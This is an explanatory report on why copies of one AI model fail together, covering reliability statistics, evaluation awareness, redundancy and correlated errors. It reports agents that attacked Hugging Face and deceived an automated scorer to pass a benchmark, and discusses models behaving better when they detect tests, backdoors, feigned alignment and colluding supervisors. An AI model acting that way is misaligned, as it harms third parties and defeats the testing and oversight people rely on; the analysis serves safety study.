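Anderson concludes that this type of misalignment can be highly correlated, so when one copy becomes misaligned in a particular context, others are likely to follow. He wants developers to take more seriously the risk that a large group of agents will suddenly start behaving harmfully, even if none has a lasting hidden goal. He considers this less dangerous than a group of AIs that have been scheming together from the start.

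He calls his claims about the incident somewhat speculative. OpenAI had deliberately disabled its monitoring systems for these tests and used models that were less likely than usual to refuse hacking tasks. When he wrote, it was also unclear how much alignment training the models had received. Copies that customers use under normal safeguards may behave differently, so the participation rates can't be applied to them.

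Anderson also expects groups of misbehaving agents to have more ambitious goals than single agents, because an agent with an ambitious goal has more reason to recruit others. He admits the evidence is mixed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did ambitious things, but their aim throughout was to pass a test.

One of the investigators, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), calls the attack "a major warning shot" and thinks it might be the last one. The attack harmed a real company, but it does not refute Hubinger's prediction, which concerned models that deceive people until it is too late to stop them. These agents tried hard to deceive an automated scorer but very rarely reasoned about hiding from humans. They attacked as soon as they found a way in, rather than waiting until nobody could stop them, and left more than a thousand transcripts in which they openly discussed what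 they were doing.

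## What does a failure-free record across many copies prove?

Thousands of copies of a model can work for a long time without accidents while sharing a disposition to fail that goes unnoticed because its trigger is rare. The developer can use this record to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate, but the calculation relies on assumptions that copies of one model often don't meet.

### The rule of three

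Suppose a model fails on a randomly chosen task with probability p, and the tasks are independent. It completes n tasks without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is high, that would take a lot of luck. Statisticians usually set the highest plausible value of p at the point where the luck needed is 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So

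p ≈ 3 / n

Under the rule of three, if a run of tasks has no failures, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is 3 divided by the number of tasks. For 3,000 tasks, the limit is 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were higher, a record this long with no failures would occur less than one time in twenty. For 99 per cent confidence, 4.6 replaces 3. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates both versions. To show that a safety function fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands, an engineer needs 30,000 demands without failure for 95 per cent confidence, or 46,000 for 99 per cent.

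Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, ask how long a clean record is likely to last. They start from no prior knowledge of the failure rate and work in hours, but the same formula holds for tasks:

P(no failure in the next N tasks) = n / (n + N)

A model that has completed 3 million tasks without a failure has an even chance of completing the next 3 million without one. If its developer had tested it on only 3,000 tasks, also without a failure, its chance of completing the next 3 million without one would be 0.1 per cent. Someone with good reasons to trust the model, independent of this record, could be more optimistic.

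### What the calculation assumes

Ladkin and Littlewood list the conditions for applying this mathematics to software. The outcome of each trial must not depend on earlier trials, the probability of failure must stay constant, future inputs must have the same distribution as past ones, and someone must have noticed every failure.

They insist that the distribution be identical, not just similar, and give an example. Some critical software has a maintenance mode, which a particular combination of inputs switches on and in which the software doesn't do its normal job. Its operating record would usually leave out maintenance sessions, since they seem irrelevant. If a new customer's equipment occasionally produces that combination, the software will fail there, no matter how long it has run without failure elsewhere.

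If people notice only a share d of failures, the limit rises to 3 / (n × d). With 3 million tasks and one failure in 50 noticed, the limit is 1 in 20,000 instead of 1 in a million. Crashes are hard to miss, but people may never notice a plausible wrong answer, and d may be close to zero if the model hides what it did.

Memory makes it harder to define a trial. Ladkin and Littlewood count everything an operating system does between start-up and shutdown as a single trial, because earlier inputs can affect how the system handles later ones. For a chatbot that starts each conversation afresh, a trial is a whole conversation, not a single message. An agent that keeps notes for weeks completes far fewer trials than tasks.

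Random sampling of words is less of a problem. Ladkin and Littlewood consider only deterministic programs, but Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, treat random numbers inside the software like random inputs from outside. For a language model, p is then the average over the operational profile of θ(x), the probability of failure on input x.

### How much evidence do 10,000 copies add?

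Extra copies help to find a shared flaw, though they don't protect against it. A hundred copies running for a day can receive as many different inputs as one copy running for a hundred days, and a flaw in the weights would show up in either case. A long record from one machine would be better evidence about wear, but wear doesn't affect weights.

Suppose that 10,000 copies each complete 300 tasks without a failure. If the 3 million tasks are independent, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1 in a million. But suppose the tasks fall into only 3,000 situations, with 1,000 tasks in each, and the situation alone decides whether the model fails. Then the first task in each situation shows whether the model fails there, and the other 999 add no information. The record contains only 3,000 independent trials, so the upper limit is 1 in 1,000.

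Between these extremes, the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of tasks, m is the number of tasks per situation, and ρ is the correlation between failures within a situation. It has the same form as the formula for correlated votes, but here the runs are on related tasks and not on one identical input.

| Correlation within a situation | Effective number of tasks | Upper limit on failure rate |
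|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,500,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 0.01 | 273,000 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 0.1 | 29,700 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 1 | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

At a correlation of 0.1, another 10,000 copies working in the same 3,000 situations would add the equivalent of only about 130 independent tasks. If those additional copies worked in 3,000 new situations instead, they would double the effective number of independent tasks.

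The formula comes from the variance of an average, so it is not exact for a record with no failures. If tasks within a given situation fail independently of each other, the formula is conservative, and the true limit can be several times lower. A bigger problem is that nobody can estimate ρ from a record with no failures. A developer could estimate it from the model's ordinary mistakes, such as spelling errors, but rare and serious failures may depend much more on the situation.

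The number of situations also depends on the kind of trigger. If a trigger reaches every copy on the same day, as a date or a software update does, each day is one trial. After a year without a failure, the upper limit on the chance of one is 3/365, or about 1 in 120 per day, whether the fleet has ten copies or a million. The fleet described earlier, which loses all 10,000 copies at once about every 27 years, would most likely have a perfect record after its first year.

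### The limits of reliability testing

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center calculated how much testing the most demanding uses would need. Their target was one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that just meets this target fails about once in 10 billion hours, so testing one unit would take 1.14 million years on average to produce a single failure. Testing 10,000 units at once would take 114 years.

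Butler and Finelli wrote that budgets rarely allow testing more than ten units at once, because such systems are very expensive. Copies of a model are much cheaper to run. A million of them running continuously would accumulate 10 billion hours in just over a year, so a developer may be able to get enough hours to demonstrate very high reliability. The hours would still have to cover enough different situations, and someone would have to notice any failures.

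Testing can also run faster than real use. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, reaching Butler and Finelli's target takes about 1.3 years of testing. They warn that this is optimistic, because checking whether an answer is correct often takes longer than producing it. For a model that writes legal advice or large programs, checking may take most of the testing time.

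Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini give data from tests of a command and control system whose developers tried to fix a fault after each failure. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing reveals the frequent faults early, and the rare ones remain. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. A fix may also introduce a new fault, so confidence in the repaired program has to come largely from running it again.

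Testing can't easily show that redundant parts fail independently. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each program fails once in 100,000 hours, so two independent programs would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failure. An engineer who took this as proof of independence would overestimate the pair's reliability by a factor of about a thousand.

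Littlewood and Strigini concluded that systems should not depend on software being that reliable. They cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry, which never allowed engineers to assume that safety-critical software fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms have to provide the rest of the protection.

Aviation regulators can partly avoid this problem by building confidence in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that the Airbus A320 series had made over 62 million flights, while flight tests before certification might provide about a thousand. At first, regulators need confidence only in a short period with a small fleet, such as the first six months. If no failures occur, that record supports a claim about the next six months with a larger fleet, and so on.

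This works best when each step is small compared with the record so far. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a fleet that adds a tenth to its total experience has a 91 per cent chance of doing so without a failure, but one that doubles it has only a 50 per cent chance. The aviation argument is stronger because engineers also start with some confidence, based on how they developed and checked the software, that it has no faults. Nobody can start with that confidence in a large language model, since even good ones answer some questions wrongly in every run.

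### "Proven in use"

Safety standards accept long experience as evidence, which they call "proven in use". According to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020), the software's binary code and the processor chip must be exactly the same as in the record, and IEC 61508 requires long-term use, for example a year or more. The standard also sets numerical criteria, such as for the failure rate and the number of operations.

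Schäbe, of the inspection company TÜV Rheinland, and Braband, of Siemens, derive similar conditions from statistics. The record must come from an environment typical of the intended use. Operators must log all failures and how long each unit was in service. If a developer fixes a bug, the new version normally counts as a different component, so its record starts again from zero. Schäbe and Braband require only a representative environment, whereas Ladkin and Littlewood require an identical distribution of inputs. Without some such allowance, hardly any record could support a claim about the future, because exact conditions rarely recur.

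They put the minimum for SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, at 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure. SIL 4, the highest level, requires 300 million hours. Braband and Schäbe's later paper on AI gives 3 million hours for SIL 1, probably by mistake, since Ladkin and Littlewood's tables give that figure for a failure rate ten times lower.

Braband and Schäbe doubt that an AI system could accumulate so many hours, so they want assessors to analyse the model itself. They are probably right about a single railway or factory system, but a million copies of a language model running at once would reach 300 million hours in less than two weeks. Meeting the other conditions would be much harder, because developers replace their models often, the same weights run on several kinds of chip, and users keep finding new things to ask. Khlaaf argues that nobody can properly assess the risk of a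 general-purpose model without first defining the conditions it should operate in. Assessors would need the same definition to decide whether a record is representative.

Schäbe and Braband illustrate the danger with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. They estimate very roughly that it had 50,000 failure-free hours before the first incident, a sixth of the SIL 1 minimum, although they seem to count each treatment as an hour. One of its software faults caused a failure only if the operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds. Operators needed practice to type that fast, so the chance of triggering the fault probably rose as they became more skilled. Their early experience with the machine would therefore have been a poor guide to its later safety.

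Their other example is Ariane 5, whose developers reduced their testing partly because the inertial unit had worked on Ariane 4. Even if the unit had worked perfectly on all 116 Ariane 4 flights up to 2003, we could use the rule of three only to put an upper limit of about 1 in 39 on its failure rate. More flights without a failure would have lowered that limit without making Ariane 5 any safer, because no Ariane 4 trajectory could trigger the fault.

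### When the trigger never occurs in testing

Running more tests helps find a rare trigger only if the tests can include it. If a trigger occurs in 1 of 100,000 tasks, a random sample of 3,000 tasks has a 97 per cent chance of missing it, but a sample of 300,000 will probably include it. No number of today's tests will reveal a trigger such as next year's date or a tool that doesn't exist yet.

Let w be the share of future tasks that are of a kind the tests never included. The record limits the failure rate on the other tasks to 3/n but gives no information about the new ones, where the model might always fail. The overall limit is therefore

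(1 − w) × 3/n + w

If 1 per cent of future tasks are of a new kind, the upper limit on the failure rate stays above 1 per cent even after a billion successful tests. In practice, a model that does well on familiar tasks will usually do well on many new ones too, but the count of successes can't establish that it will generalise this way.

Ladkin and Littlewood report a case in which the engineers didn't know a trigger existed. A developer assured assessors that its software did not depend on GPS signals, and had tried to avoid this. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended. In ordinary operation, the software would have kept adding to its clean record for as long as the GPS signal lasted. The assessors found the dependence because they changed something everyone believed to be irrelevant.

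### When the model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. If the model behaves better when it notices a test, testers can reproduce every dangerous detail of a situation and still see no failure.

Suppose a model recognises a share r of tests and always behaves well in those. In the rest, it fails with probability q, as it would in real use. Its failure rate in testing is then (1 − r) × q, and n tests without a failure give the limit

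q ≤ 3 / (n × (1 − r))

With 3 million tests, the limit on the failure rate is 1 in a million if the model never recognises a test, 1 in 10,000 if it recognises 99 per cent of them, and 1 in 100 if it recognises 99.99 per cent. If it recognises all of them, the tests set no limit.

More copies don't solve this problem, because they have the same weights and so recognise the same signs of a test. If every test uses the same invented company, for example, that one giveaway may be enough for all the copies to recognise the tests. Recognition is then not independent across tests, so even the formula above is too optimistic.

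Measuring r is also difficult. Testers can ask a model to sort transcripts into tests and real conversations, but this measures whether it can tell them apart when asked, not whether it tries to during its work or acts on its conclusion. They can also look for remarks about testing in its written reasoning, but a model might detect a test without mentioning it.

A model that knows it is being tested can still behave badly. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, a real company, knew they were working on a benchmark, but they attacked because they were mistaken about how OpenAI scored it. Copies that had read the same paper shared that mistaken belief.

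Records of real use largely avoid the problem, as long as the model doesn't misclassify real use as testing. But testers usually examine each result, while nobody checks most of what a deployed model does. Tests therefore tend to have a high d and an unknown r, and real use tends to have a high r and an unknown d.

### Forecasting failures before they happen

The rule of three doesn't account for how close a model came to failing. It gives the same result for two models that each pass 1,000 tests, even if one nearly failed several times and the other never did. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses how close a model comes to failing to predict failures too rare to appear in a test.

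For each test query they estimate an elicitation probability, which is θ(x) for one particular unwanted behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a poison gas. A query that the model refuses a hundred times in a row may still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000. The method then has three steps:

1. Take the ten queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p).
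2. Plot each score against the logarithm of the share of test queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line.
3. Extend the line to the much smaller shares that matter in a large deployment, such as the top query in 100,000.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample, gives the reason to expect a straight line. On such a line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −log p by the same factor. If that factor is two and the top query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100 million, then the top query in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the top one in 10,000 has 1 in 100, and the top one in 100,000 has 1 in 10. A test that ran 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly find no failure, even though the line already predicts a serious one at 100,000 queries.

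Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They also generated 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions for a model) and measured how often each led the model to choose a misaligned answer to two-choice questions on topics such as avoiding shutdown. They compared their forecasts with those of a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores, not just the highest.

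| What they forecast | Average error, in powers of ten | Error of the simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability for a harmful answer | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries likely to elicit a key word of a harmful answer | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

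An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, which is large for a safety estimate. But 72 per cent of the forecasts in that row were within a factor of ten, so some very large errors must have raised the average. The share within a factor of ten was 86 per cent for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The method underestimated the highest probability 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the simpler method. An underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

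Most of the misuse tests used the probability of one exact harmful sentence or key word, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key word. They correctly predicted 75 per cent of the time whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution and differ only in number. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt to a model and that users may find new uses for it. Their simulated deployments were at most about a thousand times larger than their tests, while a widely used model receives billions of queries a day. Forecasting from 1,000 test queries to a billion would require extrapolating over a range a thousand times larger than any they checked.

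The forecast also works only if rare failures are extreme cases of a pattern already visible in the tests. A model with a backdoor might have an elicitation probability near zero on every ordinary query and near one on a single secret phrase. The ten highest scores from ordinary queries would not reveal the backdoor. If a model recognises the tests and behaves well in them, its scores and the forecast will all be too low.

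Testers can instead search for failures directly, by adjusting prompts or training the model further until the behaviour appears. Jones and colleagues note that these searches may find failures too rare to occur in practice, or miss real ones by looking in the wrong place. They also suggest applying their method to live traffic after release, so that the developer can use the highest elicitation probabilities among real queries to anticipate failures before they happen. This would make the forecasts less vulnerable to changes in what people ask.

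## Can copies check one another, and do different models do better?

A flaw does less harm if something catches its effects before anyone acts on them. The easiest checker to add is a second copy of the same model. *Homogeneous Redundancy*, part of a catalogue of design patterns for responsible AI from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, recommends running several identical AI components, such as two brake controllers, and accepting a result only if the components agree. A person can review the results on which they disagree.

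### What identical components can catch

CSIRO presents the pattern as protection against AI components that may make unethical decisions and against hardware that produces malicious data. It lists extra cost and delay as drawbacks, but doesn't mention that all the components may have the same fault. Its examples include Tesla's driving computer, which has two AI chips whose results must match, and Waymo's duplicate braking and steering systems. Such duplication works well against damage, because if a defect makes one chip miscalculate, the other will probably get a different result. But if both chips run the same neural network, and it fails to detect a certain kind of obstacle, their results will match and the comparison won't reveal the error.

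Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, tested redundancy on small networks that read handwritten digits. They showed a network the same image 10,000 times and got the same output every time. They therefore didn't test two identical networks, since comparing them could reveal only random hardware errors, such as a memory bit flipped by radiation. Comparing copies of a language model that samples its words can also reveal occasional mistakes, but not wrong answers that the model gives in nearly every run.

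Changing the input can help even when the weights stay the same. One of Doran and Reif's networks misread 11 images of the digit 8. When they rotated each image through a full circle, one degree at a time, the network read each one correctly at some angles. At about 340 degrees, it read ten of the 11 correctly. But they already knew the images were eights. In real use, nobody would know which angle to trust, although different answers at different angles could at least serve as a warning.

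### When a copy can find another copy's mistake

A copy that reviews an answer has a different task from one that answers the question again. Its input includes the first copy's work, and it may be much less likely to fail on that input than the first copy was to fail on the question.

A copy is most likely to catch another copy's mistake when checking an answer is easier than producing it. Finding two factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone given 83 and 97 can confirm them with one multiplication. Similarly, a copy may overlook a double booking while drawing up a timetable and notice it when reading the finished version. The reviewer can also have information that the first copy lacked, such as the results of running a program or the document that an answer is supposed to summarise.

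Review by another copy fails when the mistake comes from something both copies have learned. If training taught the model the wrong author for a book, the reviewer will approve that answer unless it looks the book up. A shared disposition is harder to deal with, because more information may not help. A model that tends to cheat on impossible tasks may also approve of cheating when it reviews another copy's work. In the attack on Hugging Face, a few agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

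The mix of mistakes determines how much a review is worth. Suppose a model makes a mistake in 5 per cent of its answers. Half of the mistakes are slips, and half come from false facts it has learned. A second copy catches 90 per cent of the slips but only 10 per cent of the false facts. The share of answers with an uncaught mistake is then

0.05 × (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.025

so the review only halves the error rate. A developer who had tested the reviewer on slips alone would have expected a tenfold reduction. The same could happen with errors that people planted for the test. To find out how well a copy reviews its own model's work, the developer has to use mistakes that the model really makes.

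### How models judge their own answers

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own output above that of others. According to *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that leading models recognise and favour their own outputs, and that stronger recognition goes with stronger favouritism.

A model can be right to favour its own answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that early measurements of this preference did not separate bias from differences in answer quality. A model that always prefers its own answers to those of a much weaker model may be right every time.

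*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) examined the cases that matter for review, in which a model's own answer is wrong and the alternative is right. In these cases, more accurate models were more likely to prefer their own wrong answer. This fits Tan and colleagues' finding that larger models' mistakes are more often ones they repeat in every run. A model judging such a mistake of its own is likely to arrive at the same answer again. Letting the judge reason longer before its verdict reduced its preference for its own wrong answers.

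A judge can also approve wrong answers without preferring its own answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) marked models against the answers of the most accurate model from each of several companies. Each judge accepted any wrong answer that matched its own, so it overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever it had erred. The effect would be greatest for exact copies, because if a model gives the same wrong answer in every run, it will mark that answer correct for every copy.

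*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports a more direct measurement, from an experiment with 18,000 automatically scored tasks in which one AI agent handed its work to another. When both agents used the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, both failed on 90.0 per cent of the tasks on which at least one failed. The correlation between their failures was 0.92.

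Some of this probably comes from the handoff, since bad work from the first agent can make the second fail whatever model it uses. But when Bhardwaj and colleagues replaced one agent's model with a different one and kept the handoff the same, the association between failures became significantly weaker, in this experiment and in two other arrangements of agents. Choosing a replacement from another company didn't weaken it further. The work is a preprint by independent researchers, and the 90 per cent figure is for one model, so it may not hold for others.

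Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that such percentages are easy to misread. A second model can seem more independent just because it fails more or less often than the first. Suppose one agent fails on 10 per cent of tasks and the other on 20 per cent. Even if the second fails on every task that the first fails on, both fail on only half of the tasks on which at least one fails.

### Programs by different authors

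Engineers have long hoped to avoid shared faults through N-version programming, in which several teams separately write the same program and a vote among the versions decides the output. The calculations behind this method assumed that the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

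Knight and Leveson asked students at two American universities to write a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and each got a different set so that the tests wouldn't filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 finished programs on a million random cases and compared their results with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

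Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 per cent of the cases, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as expected if they had failed independently, and eight failed together on two of those cases.

Four students made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one student forgot that when three points lie on a straight line, the angle at the chosen point can be either 0 or 180 degrees. The shared faults didn't come from one university, and Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification had caused them. They suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people go wrong in the same places. They also suggest that compilers and tests may tend to catch faults that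 only one program has and miss those that come from common misconceptions.

The experiment used short programs for a single problem, written mostly by students with little professional experience. Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated it with AI systems in place of the students, in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). Agents from five companies wrote 69 programs to the same specification in three programming languages, and 48 passed the acceptance test. The figures in the table come from *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code.

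| Authors and language | Joint failures per million cases if independent | Joint failures observed |
|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal | 127 | 1,255 |
| AI agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| AI agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| AI agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

The number of joint failures was almost the same in all three languages, which suggests that the agents' mistakes had little to do with the language. Shape of Code likewise argues that programmers' mistakes and assumptions tend not to depend on the language they use.

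These results show that diverse programs fail together far less often than identical copies would, although they are often cited against diversity. Knight and Leveson's published counts imply that an average program failed on about 700 cases in a million, so two identical copies would have failed together on all 700. An average pair of different programs failed together on about 13. That is some 36 times the 0.4 expected if the programs had failed independently, but identical copies would have failed together some 54 times as often as the pair did.

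How a system uses its second version also matters. Knight and Leveson describe the flap controls of the Airbus A310, which compared the outputs of two different programs and disconnected if they differed too much. The aircraft could still fly and land safely. In a Swedish railway system, the signals turned red if two programs disagreed. Neither system had to work out which program was right, so a fault was dangerous only if both programs produced the same wrong output. A chatbot can also refuse to answer when two models disagree, but many tasks have no such safe fallback.

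### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* similarly recommends using three or more machine learning components that either perform different functions with different inputs or differ in their model, training data and development team.

Doran and Reif's digit readers give an idea of what smaller differences between models achieve. Two of their networks, which had the same type of structure but used numbers of different precision, misread 0.42 and 0.39 per cent of the test images. They gave the same wrong digit on 0.24 per cent. If their errors had been independent, that share would have been at most 0.0016 per cent. Pairing the first network with one of a different structure reduced the shared errors only to 0.19 per cent, although that network misread 1.6 per cent of the images. All these networks had learned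 from the same 60,000 images.

Kim and colleagues made the largest comparison of language models. It covered 349 models that answered about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models that answered about 14,000 questions on Helm, a Stanford University leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

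| Leaderboard | Same wrong option, average pair | If wrong options were chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by 7 percentage points on Hugging Face's leaderboard and 2 on Helm. A shared base architecture added 8 points on Hugging Face's leaderboard. Accuracy had a larger effect on Helm, where expected agreement rose from 60 to about 74 per cent if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. A developer who picks the two most accurate models available may therefore get less diversity than they would expect from two different companies.

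Company names can also mislead about how different two models are. A model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong options are much more tempting than others. Two models may agree on a wrong answer because the question is misleading, rather than because they were trained in the same way. The cause matters for explaining the result but not for redundancy, since the second model fails to correct the first either way.

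Tan and colleagues reported a more encouraging figure. Llama3.1-70B consistently repeated Qwen2.5-14B's wrong answer on only 9.6 per cent of the questions where Qwen gave the same wrong answer in every run. This figure is not directly comparable with the 60 per cent on Helm, because Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, which left out every question on which the second model would have corrected the first. Tan and colleagues included those questions, and counted an error as shared only if Llama also gave the same wrong answer in every sample.

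For example, suppose Llama gets 30 per cent of these questions wrong, gives Qwen's answer in 60 per cent of those errors, and repeats that answer in every sample in half of those cases. The measure Tan and colleagues used would then be 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 9 per cent, even though the models agree on 60 per cent of their joint errors.

The format also differed, and a question without options has many more possible wrong answers than a multiple-choice question. Llama3.1-70B has five times as many parameters as Qwen2.5-14B, so it probably knew many of the facts that Qwen had wrong. The result might be worse if the smaller model checked the larger one. The 9.6 per cent is good evidence that a second model can expose many errors that no number of copies would reveal, but it doesn't mean that the second model gives the right answer to the other 90.4 per cent.

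Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each of 20 employers used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of the applicants received no interview at all, compared with the 0.3 per cent expected if the rankings had been random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but an applicant whom one model underrated could not count on another to rank them correctly.

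### Choosing models that fail differently

A developer would like to know which models differ enough before relying on them to check each other. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, propose comparing how well their outputs compress. A compression program makes a file smaller by finding repeated patterns. If two texts have patterns in common, the program can store them together in less space than separately. The distance between texts x and y is

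NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

where C is the compressed length and xy is the two texts joined together. The distance is close to 0 if the texts are identical and close to 1 if they have nothing in common. Tieman and Markou also compressed scrambled versions of the texts and removed the part of the distance that came only from how often each character occurs.

Researchers measured how much the writing of 38 models differed on 100 open-ended prompts, then tested the same models on ten sets of questions with known answers. They scored each pair of models for shared wrong answers, with 0 as the level expected by chance after allowing for how tempting each wrong answer is. Pairs whose writing differed more shared fewer wrong answers, with the average score falling from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar. When the researchers compared the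 meaning of the outputs instead, the most and least similar pairs had almost the same average score.

The method is practical because it needs no access to a model's weights and no answer key, but it is a weak guide to any particular pair. After Tieman and Markou allowed for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the rank correlation was −0.216, which corresponds to about 5 per cent of the remaining variation. Even the most distant pairs shared more wrong answers than chance would produce.

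Bhardwaj and colleagues take a different approach and try to certify a system without assuming that its parts fail independently. Consider four agents in sequence, each of which does its part correctly 75 per cent of the time. If they were independent, the whole sequence would succeed 32 per cent of the time. Without that assumption, the true figure could be anything from 0 to 75 per cent, depending on whether their failures fall on different tasks or the same ones. (In a sequence where every part must work, failures that coincide are an advantage. For redundant parts they are the problem.)

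The range of possible success rates narrows if the developer measures how often groups of agents succeed together. A computer can then search all the failure patterns consistent with those measurements, allowing for sampling error, to find the lowest possible success rate. In a four-stage system, ten such measurements gave a minimum of 25 per cent, and adding four more raised it to 41 per cent. Unlike multiplying the stages' success rates, this method does not assume that the stages fail independently. But it needs plenty of data from the whole system in operation, and its minimum may not hold for tasks that differ from those in the data.

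Bhardwaj and colleagues also prove that assuming a particular form of dependence can be worse than assuming nothing. If the form is wrong, more data only narrows the estimate around the wrong number, and the developer can't detect the error from the result.

### When checkers discuss their verdicts

In all these comparisons, the models answer separately. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that see each other's opinions over several rounds. The agents reviewed computer code, job applications and scientific papers. In each case, the agents' scores moved closer together, drifted towards the ends of the scale and then became harder to change.

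Convergence could be good if the agents were converging on the truth, so its consequences matter more than the scores. For code, review reduced the total number of security weaknesses but made certain kinds more common, because the reviewers overlooked the same ones. In hiring, Ganesh and colleagues told one agent to favour certain groups. The other agents picked up the bias and kept it after that agent was removed.

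Running the system again with a different random seed did not solve the problem, and neither did mixing models from different developers. A developer can keep the checkers more independent by collecting every verdict before any checker sees another's, but the checkers then miss whatever they might have learned from discussion.

*Scaling Sameness*, from the Australian research group Gradient Institute, advises operators to treat unanimous agreement on new or ambiguous questions as a possible warning sign, because a shared failure looks just like successful confirmation. It also recommends checks that use different methods, such as human review and fixed rules.

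### Do alignment techniques fail together?

Different models may share dispositions as well as wrong answers, because developers train them in similar ways. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines seven alignment techniques, methods meant to keep a model from pursuing harmful aims. Developers often hope to combine techniques so that one works if another fails, but techniques that fail under the same conditions add little protection.

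Dung and Mai compared the techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. They found the most overlap among three techniques that fit easily into the way companies already train models:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which training reinforces the answers that people rate highly.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which another model gives the ratings on the basis of written principles.
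- Weak-to-strong generalization, in which a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model.

Five of the seven conditions could make all three techniques fail. AI capabilities may advance very far or very suddenly, a model may learn early in training to feign good behaviour, or judging work may be no easier than doing it. A model may also apply its training differently in new situations, or training on one narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, may make it misbehave more widely. In the two techniques that use AI supervisors, the supervisor may also collude with the model being trained.

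Other combinations look better, such as AI debate with representation engineering. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which might expose a model that is only pretending to behave well. Representation engineering finds and alters the patterns inside a model that represent concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai consider the two largely complementary, although both could fail if a model generalises from its training in a dangerous way. They add that nobody has yet shown that debate works in a state-of-the-art model.

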